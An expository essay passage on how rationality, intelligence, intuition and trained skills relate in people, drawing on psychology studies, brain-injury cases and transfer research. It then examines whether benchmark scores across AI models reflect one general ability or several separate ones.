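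Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later built a test of rational thinking with twenty parts. Their own data gave critics an argument. Ritchie (2017), in a review of their book *The Rationality Quotient*, points out that the total score correlated at 0.695 with a short set of verbal tests of the sort found in intelligence tests. Ritchie concludes that intelligence tests already measure rationality to a large extent. (He writes that the tests share "over two thirds" of their variance, but the square of 0.695 is 48%, which fits the figure of nearly 50% that he also gives.)

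Single tasks can each correlate with intelligence at about 0.3 while their total correlates with it at about 0.7. For example, if twenty tasks each correlate at 0.3 with intelligence and at 0.15 with one another, their sum correlates with intelligence at 0.68. The correlation is higher for the sum because differences peculiar to each task partly cancel out when the scores are added. So Ritchie is right that someone with a high total is likely to be intelligent, but Stanovich can also be right that an intelligent person may be bad at avoiding a particular error.

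*Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) tested 331 adults aged 18 to 35 in Atlanta, about half of whom had never been to college. It used a statistical method that estimates what several tests have in common and removes the random error in each. Rationality correlated with general intelligence at 0.54 and with fluid intelligence at 0.56. Ritchie had expected this kind of analysis to give a figure even higher than 0.695. Both correlations were lower, but they rested on only three tests of rationality.

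Measurement error can make the correlation between two tests much lower than the correlation between the abilities they measure. A test's *reliability*, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how far its scores reflect stable differences between people instead of chance. One of Burgoyne's tests of rationality, made up of problems like the boxer ones, had a reliability of 0.46, and Raven's had 0.81. If two abilities correlate at 0.54, scores on two such tests would correlate at only 0.54 × √(0.46 × 0.81), or about 0.33, which is the figure Burgoyne and colleagues found. The true relation may therefore be closer than Stanovich's correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 suggest, although he and West say that, even after allowing for error, it is weak enough for many intelligent people to be irrational.

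The other two tests were Peter Wason's card task and a set of problems in which people must recognise that someone is more likely to be a bank teller than a bank teller and a feminist, however feminist the person sounds. On average, people got fewer than one of the ten card problems right, so their scores on that task probably varied too little to correlate strongly with anything.

Burgoyne and colleagues dropped a fourth test because people who did better on the other tests gave less accurate answers on it. They had to estimate the chance that a patient had a disease, much as in the virus problem. In one item the right answer was 67%, but someone who repeated the accuracy of the medical test would say 99.5%, which is further off than a baffled person's guess of 50%. That may explain the result, but Burgoyne's team acknowledge that the result could also be evidence against a single ability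 to be rational.

They also measured *attention control*, the ability to keep to a goal despite distractions, for example by looking away from a flashing light. It correlated with rationality at 0.49. It fully accounted for rationality's link with working memory and partly accounted for its link with fluid intelligence. This fits Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway's 2016 version of Thomson's theory, in which most difficult tests draw on a limited set of shared processes for controlling attention.

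These results don't establish how well reasoners choose actions, because none of Burgoyne's tasks involved choosing an action to reach a goal. By the definitions used here, the card task is mainly symbolic reasoning, and the other three are prediction. The decision rules test in Merkle's study comes a little closer, since people choose between products, but they are told which rule to follow, so it partly measures how well they apply rules. The simulations are still the best evidence on how well reasoners choose actions.

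Ritchie asked whether tests of rationality predict anything in life that intelligence tests don't. Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues had already found some evidence in 2007 that they do. Burgoyne and colleagues report that people who scored lower on a set of decision-making tests had experienced more bad outcomes from their decisions, even compared with others of the same fluid intelligence. *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019), a later chapter from Stanovich's group, argues that the two are separate concepts and that researchers should therefore study rational thinking in its own right. One reason for separating them is that people taking an intelligence test are told to try their best, but in everyday life they are rarely told when to think hard. Someone who could easily solve the bat-and-ball problem may still not be inclined to check her first answer.

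### Reasoning and intuition

Psychologists can measure intuition by how well people pick up a pattern or by how good their quick answers are. The two measures give different results.

In 2010 Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues tested 153 English students aged 16 to 18 on *implicit learning*, which means picking up regularities without trying to. The students pressed a key to show where a stimulus had appeared on a screen. Its position usually followed one sequence, and sometimes a different one. Students gradually became faster when it followed the usual sequence, though nobody had told them there was one. Kaufman's team measured learning by how much faster each student responded to the usual sequence than to the other one.

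Implicit learning was only weakly related to intelligence, less strongly than deliberate learning of pairs of items, and it was unrelated to working memory. It was somewhat related to verbal analogies and mental speed, and students who were better at it did better in French and German exams. Learning a language depends partly on absorbing patterns that nobody has explained to the learner, so the exam results make it more plausible that the task measured something real.

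The weak relation may depend on how the task is scored. *Accuracy-based measures provide a better measure of sequence learning than reaction time-based measures* compares two ways of scoring a similar task. Scores based on speed correlated with Raven's at 0.29, and scores based on accuracy at 0.50. Differences in speed are often noisy, which would make the relation look weaker than it is. But a task that rewards accuracy may also encourage people to look for the sequence deliberately, in which case it wouldn't measure intuition alone.

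Quick answers to reasoning problems are more clearly related to cognitive ability. In 2020 Matthieu Raoelison, Valerie Thompson and Wim De Neys asked people for a quick first answer and then a considered one, as Bago and De Neys had done. Cognitive ability correlated at 0.42 with getting the answer right the first time, but at only 0.13 with changing a wrong answer to a right one. This suggests that able people succeed mainly because their first answers are right, rather than because they correct wrong ones.

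Burgoyne and colleagues describe a similar 2018 finding by Thompson's team, which used a standard intelligence test. One explanation is that abler people have practised reasoning about probabilities so much that it has become automatic. Their good intuition would then come from earlier reasoning, not from a general gift for recognition. The correlation would also fit the objection that quick answers to logic problems sometimes come from a shortcut, since abler people may have better shortcuts.

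So good reasoners tend to have good intuitions about reasoning problems, but they are at most somewhat better than others at absorbing hidden patterns. We can't infer much from either result about the colleague at the dam, whose sense that a gate is failing depends on his thirty years there.

### How uneven one person can be

Many of the correlations above are around 0.5, which is high for psychology but still allows a person to be much better at one ability than another. Suppose 1,000 people take two tests whose scores follow a bell curve. The table shows how many of the top 100 on the first test would also be in the top 100 on the second.

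| Correlation | In the top tenth on both | In the top tenth on the first test only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 19 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 68 |
| 0.8 | 56 | 44 |

With a correlation of 0.5, people in the top tenth for reasoning are about three times as likely as average to be in the top tenth for forecasting. But about two thirds of these best reasoners are not in the top tenth for forecasting, and 16% of the best reasoners are below average at it. If the dam needed one excellent forecaster, testing applicants' reasoning would be much better than choosing at random, but much worse than looking at their past forecasts.

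Real tests contain some error, which makes people look more uneven than they are. Someone who just missed the top tenth on one test might have reached it on another day.

### When brain injury separates abilities

Correlations across people can't show whether two abilities depend on the same parts of the brain. The lengths of people's left and right legs correlate almost perfectly, but an injury can damage one leg and spare the other. Psychologists therefore look for dissociations, cases where a brain injury impairs one ability but not another.

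One of the most famous cases is a patient known as EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. He was a successful accountant with a family. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumour that was pressing on the front of his brain, and had to remove parts of both frontal lobes with it. Afterwards he still scored well above average on intelligence tests. But against advice, he went into business with a disreputable partner and lost his savings. He also could not keep a job, and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. He compared the seating plans, menus and atmosphere of each, drove past to see how busy they were, and still couldn't decide.

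In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested EVR on hypothetical social problems. He was at least as good as healthy people at thinking of possible actions and predicting their consequences. He apparently had what he needed to make a sensible choice but could not make it. Mara at the dam, who forecasts well but decides badly, has a milder version of this problem.

Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess devised a test for this kind of difficulty. In 1991 they sent three patients with frontal injuries to a shopping street to buy a few items, find out some facts and be in a certain place at a certain time, while following rules such as entering a shop only to buy something. Each errand was easy, and the patients had normal or high scores on intelligence tests, but they broke rules, left errands unfinished and worked far less efficiently than healthy people.

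Both results depend on whether the tests showed that reasoning was intact. Standard intelligence tests include vocabulary and general knowledge, which people can keep after losing some of their ability to solve new problems. In 1995 Duncan, Burgess and Emslie studied three patients with frontal lobe damage who had high scores on a standard test but scored 22 to 38 points lower on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. If EVR had a similar gap between scores, he may have lost a general ability that his intelligence test hardly measured, and his case would be weaker evidence that reasoning and goal optimisation are separate.

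María Roca, Duncan and colleagues examined this explanation in 2010 with 44 patients who had frontal injuries. They gave the patients fluid intelligence tests and several tests that frontal patients usually find hard, and asked whether the patients still did worse than healthy people with the same fluid intelligence. On a classic test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, lower fluid intelligence was enough to explain the patients' whole deficit.

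Fluid intelligence could not fully account for frontal patients' difficulties with explaining proverbs, recognising social blunders and doing the Hotel task. In the Hotel task, people have fifteen minutes to try five jobs, such as making up bills and looking up telephone numbers. Each job takes too long to finish, so they have to remember to move on. The deficits on these three tasks seemed to be linked to damage in one region, at the front of the right frontal lobe. The Hotel task is similar to Shallice and Burgess's errands, so dividing time between several goals appears to require something besides the ability to solve new problems.

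Researchers have also tested whether intuitive prediction can be separated from conscious memory. In a 1996 experiment by Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire, people saw one or more of four patterned cards, guessed whether the weather would be rainy or sunny, and were then told whether they were right. Each card was only a partly reliable sign of rain or sunshine, so memorising single trials helped little.

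Patients with amnesia improved about as fast as healthy people over the first 50 trials, though they remembered little about the session afterwards. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which affects structures deep in the brain, hardly improved over those trials but remembered the session normally. Psychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*. It is stronger evidence for separate systems than either group's results alone, because a difference in difficulty between the two tasks can't explain both results. Knowlton and colleagues concluded that the brain has separate systems for learning habits and for remembering events.

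Defenders of a single system have a good answer to half of this. In 1998 Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki showed, for a related task, that a model with only one memory could sort items nearly normally but recognise them poorly if its memories were blurred. Similarly, someone with poor eyesight can tell a bus from a bicycle but may not be able to read the number on the bus. Amnesic patients might therefore predict the weather using memories that are too faint for them to describe the session.

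The Parkinson's patients remembered well but predicted badly, so blurred memory can't explain their results. In 2006 David Lagnado and colleagues found that healthy people who had learned to predict the weather from the cards could also say fairly accurately how much each card mattered, so the task may not depend on intuition. Daphna Shohamy and colleagues had found in 2004 that Parkinson's patients could learn a similar task normally when they saw the cards and the outcome together, instead of guessing and being corrected. Their difficulty was therefore mainly with learning by trial and error, which is a narrower problem than a loss of intuition.

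## Does training people in one kind improve the others?

People who reason well also tend to forecast well, but it doesn't follow that a course in reasoning would improve anyone's forecasts. Chess players, for example, do better than non-players on tests of cognitive ability. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) puts the gap at half a standard deviation, equivalent to about 7.5 IQ points. Chess might make people cleverer, or clever people might be more likely to take up chess and stay with it. To find out, researchers have to teach chess to people who didn't choose it and see what else improves.

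Psychologists call it *near transfer* when practising one skill improves a closely related one, and *far transfer* when it improves a loosely related one. Someone who can cook spaghetti bolognese will find chicken pasta easier, which is near transfer. If learning Latin made people better at mathematics, that would be far transfer.

### Identical elements

For more than two thousand years, educated Europeans believed that hard subjects train the mind in general, a theory called *formal discipline*. Nisbett's *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* quotes Plato's claim that arithmetic makes even dull people quicker. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) write in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* that the Romans added grammar, medieval scholars logic, and the humanists Latin and Greek.

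Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether practising one skill improves very similar ones. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they had improved considerably. They then judged other shapes, such as triangles and circles, without learning the answers. All but one person improved less on these than on shapes like the ones they had practised, and some showed no transfer.

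Skill didn't spread equally even between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and only 3.1 for an area of 42. A single jump like this could be chance, but four of the six sets of guesses that Thorndike and Woodworth checked had too many for chance to explain. In other experiments, people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*, and then tried to spot other kinds of word. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that improving one skill rarely improves another by the same amount, however similar the two are, and may make it worse.

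They proposed that practice at one task improves another only where the two share *identical elements*. An element can be a remembered fact, such as what 49 square centimetres looks like, which helps in judging the area of a circle as well as a rectangle. It can also be a habit, such as adding a little to each guess because one's guesses tend to be low.

The experiments had few participants and no control group. The missing control group can't explain why the researchers found so little transfer, because any gain from taking the same test twice would have looked like transfer. A more serious limit is that they never tested distant skills. They thought it obvious that practice in noticing words would not help with mental arithmetic. They also did not test whether practice makes people quicker to learn something new. Even so, psychologists largely gave up on formal discipline.

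### Chess, music and working memory

A later version of the idea was that if many tasks depend on working memory, exercises that strengthen it might improve all of them. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that people who practised a working-memory task became better at puzzles like Raven's matrices. Supporters of chess and music lessons made similar arguments.

Sala and Gobet combined the results of experiments on children and young adolescents. The table shows how many standard deviations more the trained children improved than the control group on other mental tests and schoolwork.

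| Training | All studies | Control group did nothing | Control group did another activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | Not given separately | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The benefit of music training, on an IQ scale, falls from nearly four points to less than half a point when the control group also does an activity. That smaller figure and the last figure for working memory are both too small to distinguish from zero.

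The type of control group matters because children who get special lessons may do better for reasons unrelated to what the lessons teach. They know that someone expects them to improve, and the excitement of doing something new may make them try harder on the final test. Children who spend the same time learning another activity share these advantages, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the chess or music.

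Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tests by 0.46 when the control group did nothing and by 0.44 when it did another activity. A real benefit can evidently still show up even though the other activity may also train the mind. In a later analysis, *Working memory training in typically developing children*, Sala and Gobet found that gains on memory tests were larger the more the test resembled the training, as the theory of identical elements predicts.

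*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) extended the analysis to adults and to video games, with almost 22,000 participants. After correcting for placebo effects and for journals' tendency to publish positive results, it found zero far transfer for every age group and every type of training. It also explains how small samples could have made early studies look so promising. A typical study had about 20 people in each group, but it would have needed about 175 to reliably detect a realistic effect size of 0.3. Small studies usually miss an effect of that size, and those that do find one tend to exaggerate it.

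Music training still has the strongest case for improving other abilities. Sala and Gobet (2020), in *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children*, again concluded that music lessons have no general benefit in well-designed studies. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* reanalysed their data and objected that they had excluded near transfer for the music groups but not for the control groups. If a control group learned to draw, its gains on a test of visual skill could count against music. The reanalysis found a benefit from music training that was unlikely to be due to chance.

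The complaint is fair, because the comparison should treat both groups alike. But if the benefit depends on including skills close to music, such as telling sounds apart, it gives little reason to expect musicians to get better at deduction or forecasting. Gobet and Sala maintain in *Cognitive training* that far transfer is zero overall and hardly varies between types of training.

### Rules that transfer

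Lehman and colleagues thought that psychologists had abandoned formal discipline too soon. They tested graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan when they began their studies and again two years later. One multiple-choice question was about batting averages in baseball, the proportion of a player's attempts that are hits. Students had to explain why the best average is often about .450 two weeks into a season, though no player has ever finished a season that high. The correct answer was that a high average after so few games may be luck. The wrong answers included stress and better pitching.

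Psychology and medical students became much better at such questions over the two years, while law and chemistry students did not clearly improve. Psychology, medical and law students improved on "if … then" problems like Wason's card task, but chemistry students did not.

Lehman and colleagues then compared first-year and third-year students at another university, UCLA. In the social branches of psychology, third-year students got 64% of the statistical questions right and first-year students 41%. The figures for chemistry were 34% and 29%. In the more biological branches of psychology, third-year students did worse than first-year students, but that comparison included only 17 students in total.

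The students had chosen their subjects, so those who chose psychology may have been readier to learn statistics. It is less likely that the psychology and medical students just matured faster, because all four groups at Michigan improved slightly, and by similar amounts, in verbal reasoning. Practice at the test can't explain the gains, because medical students who retook it after six weeks did no better.

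Lehman and colleagues attribute the differences to what students learn in each subject. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with chance and with causes that are hard to separate. Lawyers deal with permissions and obligations, which have the same form as many "if … then" problems. Chemists don't need to deal with any of these in their first years of graduate school.

In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett found that even brief, abstract training in statistics improved people's reasoning about everyday events. People who learned from examples in one subject improved as much in quite different subjects as in that one. In the same year, Patricia Cheng and colleagues found that a whole course in logic did not improve performance on the card task, but a brief lesson on how obligations work did. Lehman's team suggest that people best learn rules they already partly know from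 experience. Most people know something about chance from seeing lucky streaks end, but few have needed to use "if" as logicians do.

In the American intelligence agency's tournament, a team of university researchers called the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or not. The training, which took no more than an hour, taught people to start from base rates, average independent estimates, revise their forecasts in proportion to new evidence, and look out for common biases. Over four annual rounds, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 12% better than those of the untrained. A 10% improvement would lower an average score from 0.20 to 0.18.

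The untrained forecasters took no alternative course, which is the same weakness that made music lessons look useful. But in the first year, some forecasters took a different course that taught them to question their assumptions and imagine the best and worst outcomes, and they did as well as those who had studied probability. So the benefit may not have come from the rules of probability, and either course might just have made people take more care. Trained forecasters revised their forecasts more often that year, which explained part of their advantage. A placebo effect seems unlikely to explain the whole benefit, because the enthusiasm from an hour's course would have had to last for months.

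In the fourth year, trained forecasters were more accurate when they reported comparing an event with similar past ones. This supports teaching base rates, although better forecasters may just be more likely to use them.

### What schooling adds

School is by far the longest training that most people receive. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. Children who do well on intelligence tests also tend to stay at school longer, so the paper included only studies that used one of three methods to try to separate this effect from the effect of schooling on intelligence.

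| Comparison | Gain per extra year, in IQ points |
|---|---|
| People with similar earlier test scores but different amounts of education | 1.2 |
| People who did or didn't have to stay longer because the law changed | 2.1 |
| Children born just before or just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

Norway provides an example of the second method. Between 1955 and 1972 it raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different places. Men who had to stay longer gained about 3.7 points per extra year on the test they took for military service.

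The 5.2-point figure may overstate the lasting benefit, because none of those studies followed the children into adulthood. It also includes tests of reading, arithmetic and other material that schools teach directly. On the remaining tests the gain was 3.8 points.

*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the first method can exaggerate the benefit too. A childhood test measures ability imperfectly. Among children with the same score, those who later go to university are on average more able than their scores suggest, and the method wrongly counts the difference as an effect of university. When Eriksson's team corrected for this and for the limits of the adult test in a large British study, the estimated gain fell to 0.4 points per year of higher education. This objection doesn't apply to studies that use changes in the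 law, because such changes lengthen schooling regardless of a child's ability.

Higher scores do not necessarily mean higher general ability (*g*). *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) studied 1,091 Scots who took ten tests at about 70. Most had also taken an intelligence test at 11. If schooling had raised *g*, people with more schooling should have done better on all ten tests, especially those most closely related to *g*. The data better fitted a model in which schooling improved seven particular skills but not *g*. The three tests that showed no benefit all required people to hold a sequence in mind, for example to repeat numbers backwards.

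Matrix reasoning was one of the seven skills, so schooling may improve reasoning without improving everything. But the rival models also fitted well, and the study relied on the kind of comparison that Eriksson's team criticise. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's larger collection of data could not settle the question either, because most of its studies reported scores on separate tests rather than *g*.

### Which kinds improve which

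The courses in statistics and forecasting taught general rules and had people apply them to varied examples. A rule such as "small samples can mislead" is useful for judging both batting averages and universities, so it can be an identical element in problems that otherwise have nothing in common. Much of what a chess player learns, by contrast, is arrangements of pieces that occur only in chess. This explanation is plausible, but researchers arrived at it after seeing which courses worked. A direct test would teach the same rule to two groups, one with varied examples and one with similar ones.

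Most of the successes are also within a single kind of intelligence. Statistics and forecasting courses improve prediction, which is what they teach. In 1990, Richard Larrick and colleagues found that teaching people to weigh costs and benefits, a form of goal optimisation, improved their judgements. There is much less evidence that training in one kind improves another.

| Training | Tested on | Result |
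|---|---|---|
| Prediction, as part of a degree in psychology or medicine | Symbolic reasoning ("if … then" problems) | Better, but the students learned much else too |
| Goal optimisation, through chess | Schoolwork and mental tests, including reasoning | Little or no benefit in the one study with an active control group |
| Goal optimisation, through running the simulated sugar factory | Prediction (questions about how output would respond) | No better |
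| Instruction in how to reach the factory's target | Goal optimisation (controlling output) | Better only when people also thought aloud |

In *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking*, Neilens (2005) taught people the law of large numbers, which states that the average of a larger sample tends to be closer to the true average. They then reasoned more statistically about everyday problems, but the training eliminated bias only in the reasons they wrote down. It may therefore have changed their deliberate reasoning more than their intuitive first impressions.

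Cheng's team tested logic students on the card task but not on forecasting, so their results don't show whether training in deduction improves prediction. The forecasting tournament scored only forecasts, so its results can't show whether the trained forecasters also made better decisions. In the dam example, a forecasting course could help Olga, whose forecast was too low, but not Mara, who forecast well but decided badly.

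## Do the four go together across AI systems?

Researchers can test a group of AI models on a set of benchmarks, much as they give a group of people a set of mental tests, and calculate whether models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The comparison with people is inexact because companies build models partly to score well on benchmarks. Many models are also near-copies of one another, so it is hard to say how many independent models a sample contains.

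### One factor behind most scores

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) was an early study of this kind. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models listed on the website Hugging Face in March 2024 and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Each model had taken twelve tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and specialist knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive and averaged 0.73, whereas people's scores on different mental tests usually correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

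Part of this difference comes from the tests. A typical test had about 300 questions, more than a person could answer without tiring, so luck had little effect on the scores. Among the tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a full intelligence test, and none measured spatial ability, memory span or speed.

Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general factor but found only one, which combined reading with specialist knowledge. They were also unsure whether the general factor measured intelligence or *achievement*, meaning what a model had already learned. Intelligence tests are supposed to use unfamiliar problems, but training data drawn from much of the internet may have included similar ones. The models they tested are now old and predate reasoning models.

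More recent models show a similar pattern. The research group Epoch AI compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, and reports a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If mathematics and coding were largely separate skills, we would expect a bigger gap. But some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. Some benchmarks also cover models from 2019 to 2025, which could raise the correlations because almost any test would rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one.

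Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reduced this problem by comparing models released at about the same time. He used four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. For each period he calculated the *first component*, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models.

| Period | Models | Variation captured by the first component |
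|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks scores rose together while every company followed the same recipe of larger networks and more data, then diverged when companies began to specialise and reasoning models arrived.

The last figure is very weak evidence for this, because it comes from four models. If four models took four unrelated tests, the best weighted sum would still capture about 60% of the variation on average. The earlier fall, from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, is a little more convincing, because each period had seven models. It came when Krakauer added a fifth benchmark, which consisted of graduate-level science questions. But the best models were also approaching full marks on the easier tests, and correlations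 tend to fall when scores bunch at the top.

A larger sample suggests that the general factor is still strong. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the studies used different methods. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that factor analysis allows for errors specific to one test, such as those caused by an awkward answer format, whereas the method behind Krakauer's components doesn't.

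### What one factor leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from 2025, looks for patterns beyond the general one. The first component captured about half the variation in a large set of benchmarks. The second component had these weights:

| Benchmark | What it involves | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer desktop | 0.37 |
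| OSWorld | Operating a computer desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath, top tier | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Seeing where a ball will roll | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if, relative to its general level, it is better at practical computer tasks and worse at advanced mathematics and vision. When the analyst showed the weights to a colleague, he recognised the pattern as that of Anthropic's Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

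This is some of the best evidence that goal optimisation and symbolic reasoning do not always go together across AI systems, since the computer tasks mostly require goal optimisation and advanced mathematics mostly requires symbolic reasoning. But the component was only borderline statistically significant, and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

Later data support the pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's scores in the two subjects with its own general level. Most generations scored above that level in software engineering and below it in mathematics, though the mathematics gap had almost closed for the two latest models. A model that is relatively weak at mathematics can still be good at it. Six months later, Levent Alpöge used Claude to find the proof of the Riemann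 hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified.

Krakauer makes a stronger claim, that models gain one ability at the expense of another. After removing the first component from five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing that component would produce a similar average even if no ability harmed any other. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average score. A model that is above its average on one test must then be below it on another, and with five tests this makes the average correlation about −0.25.

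Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, but Krakauer's statistical tests didn't confirm a second component.

### Four axes instead of one

A single score works badly when people and AI models are ranked together, because the right order depends on the test. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. An analysis from September 2026 therefore estimates four separate abilities for every test-taker, human or AI.

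Each benchmark in the analysis has a difficulty and a weight for each ability. Suppose a four-option multiple-choice test has a difficulty of 2 and weights of 1 for the first ability, 0.5 for the third and 0 for the others. A model with a first ability of 2 and a third ability of 1 has a weighted total of 2.5, which is 0.5 above the difficulty. An S-shaped curve converts this difference into a 62% chance of knowing the answer. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so the expected score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.62, or about 72%.

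In this set-up, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, which is doubtful for goal optimisation. Mara's accurate forecast at the dam, for example, didn't make up for her poor decision rule. The analysts also tried a version in which a task requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

They had little data to work with. Only 6% of the cells in the table contained a score, and the average test-taker had about six. At first, repeated runs of the analysis found different sets of axes. They agreed on one set only after the analysts added two assumptions:

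- Human experts are at least as good as skilled non-experts at every ability, and a committee is at least as good as its members.
- A new model is probably better than the one before it in the same family, especially after a long gap.

Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently on one axis. The four axes predicted withheld scores much better than a single axis did, so they capture something real. But both assumptions bias the analysis towards finding abilities that rise together, so it is weak evidence of how independent the abilities are.

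| Axis | Tests that define it | Nearest kind of intelligence | Where it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Symbolic reasoning | The solver must find the rule as well as apply it, and predicting where a ball will roll is prediction |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science and research-level mathematics | Symbolic reasoning | Much of the score depends on remembering facts |
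| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks and freelance projects | Goal optimisation | The tasks also require knowledge, and often vision |
| Older question answering | Older tests of reading and general knowledge | None | The tests mainly measure knowledge and understanding of language |

None of the tests that best define the axes asks for the probability of a future event, so prediction has no axis of its own. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, but we can't infer from this whether the best AI forecasters are also the best at mathematics or planning.

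Intuition is missing too, because benchmarks usually record whether an answer is right, not how the model reached it. One way to study intuition is to turn off a model's written reasoning, as Haznitrama and colleagues did with four models on puzzles like Raven's matrices. The models did better without reasoning on multiple-choice puzzles written in text, but results for other versions were mixed. Four models are too few to show whether those that answer best without written reasoning also reason best.

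### From a general factor to a general ability

Many people take the correlations between benchmarks as evidence that AI models have a general ability. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.
2. A single factor summarises most of the differences between models.
3. The best explanation is that all the benchmarks draw on one underlying ability.
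4. A model with more of this ability will therefore also be better at tasks that nobody has tested.

The first two premises are well supported for the benchmarks that researchers have studied. The inference to one underlying ability is much weaker, because other things could produce the same correlations.

Later models are better at almost everything, so two unrelated abilities could correlate across models just because both improve with release date. Similarly, taller children in a primary school know more words only because they tend to be older. Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47% of the variation in school arithmetic scores and 72% in graduate-level science scores. If nothing else connected the two sets of scores, they would correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58.

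The actual correlations were higher. When Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over time from five benchmarks, the average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variation captured by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. So release dates explain some, but far from all, of the general factor. Removing the trend doesn't correct for differences in size and cost, which can be large even among models released in the same month.

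Models also learn from overlapping collections of text. Text that all models learn equally well can't alone explain why some do better than others. But some models may absorb more of the same text, and so improve at many unrelated tasks at once. This resembles Thomson's theory that people's test scores correlate because the tests share many small elements.

Finally, developers train their models for every important benchmark. A rich company can pay separately for better training in mathematics, coding and office work. Its models will then lead in all three, even if progress in one does not improve the others.

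Epoch's article on Claude describes two possible worlds. In the *deep* world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the *contingent* world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

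AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, which fits the contingent reading. Early language models fit the deep reading better, because they overtook specialised programs at many language tasks after being trained only to predict the next word. Epoch takes Claude's unevenness as slight evidence for the contingent reading, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and Claude didn't become outstanding at mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for the contingent reading, though such training might still help with other tasks.

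Epoch suggests finding a test of something unusual that models were not trained on, and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. They should follow it in the deep world but need not in the contingent world. Outsiders can't see a model's training data, so it is hard for them to know what is unusual for that model.

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test. They adapted three psychological tests used with people: matrix puzzles, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. This favours the deep reading, but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.97. The tests are also famous, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of them.

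However, scores on matrix puzzles presented as pictures correlated at only 0.09 with the general average. They correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, though that figure is based on just six models. If it holds up, solving visual puzzles is a partly separate ability that the standard benchmarks hardly measure.

A clearer test than comparing finished products would be to train a model on one task and see whether it improves on another, because this changes one thing at a time.

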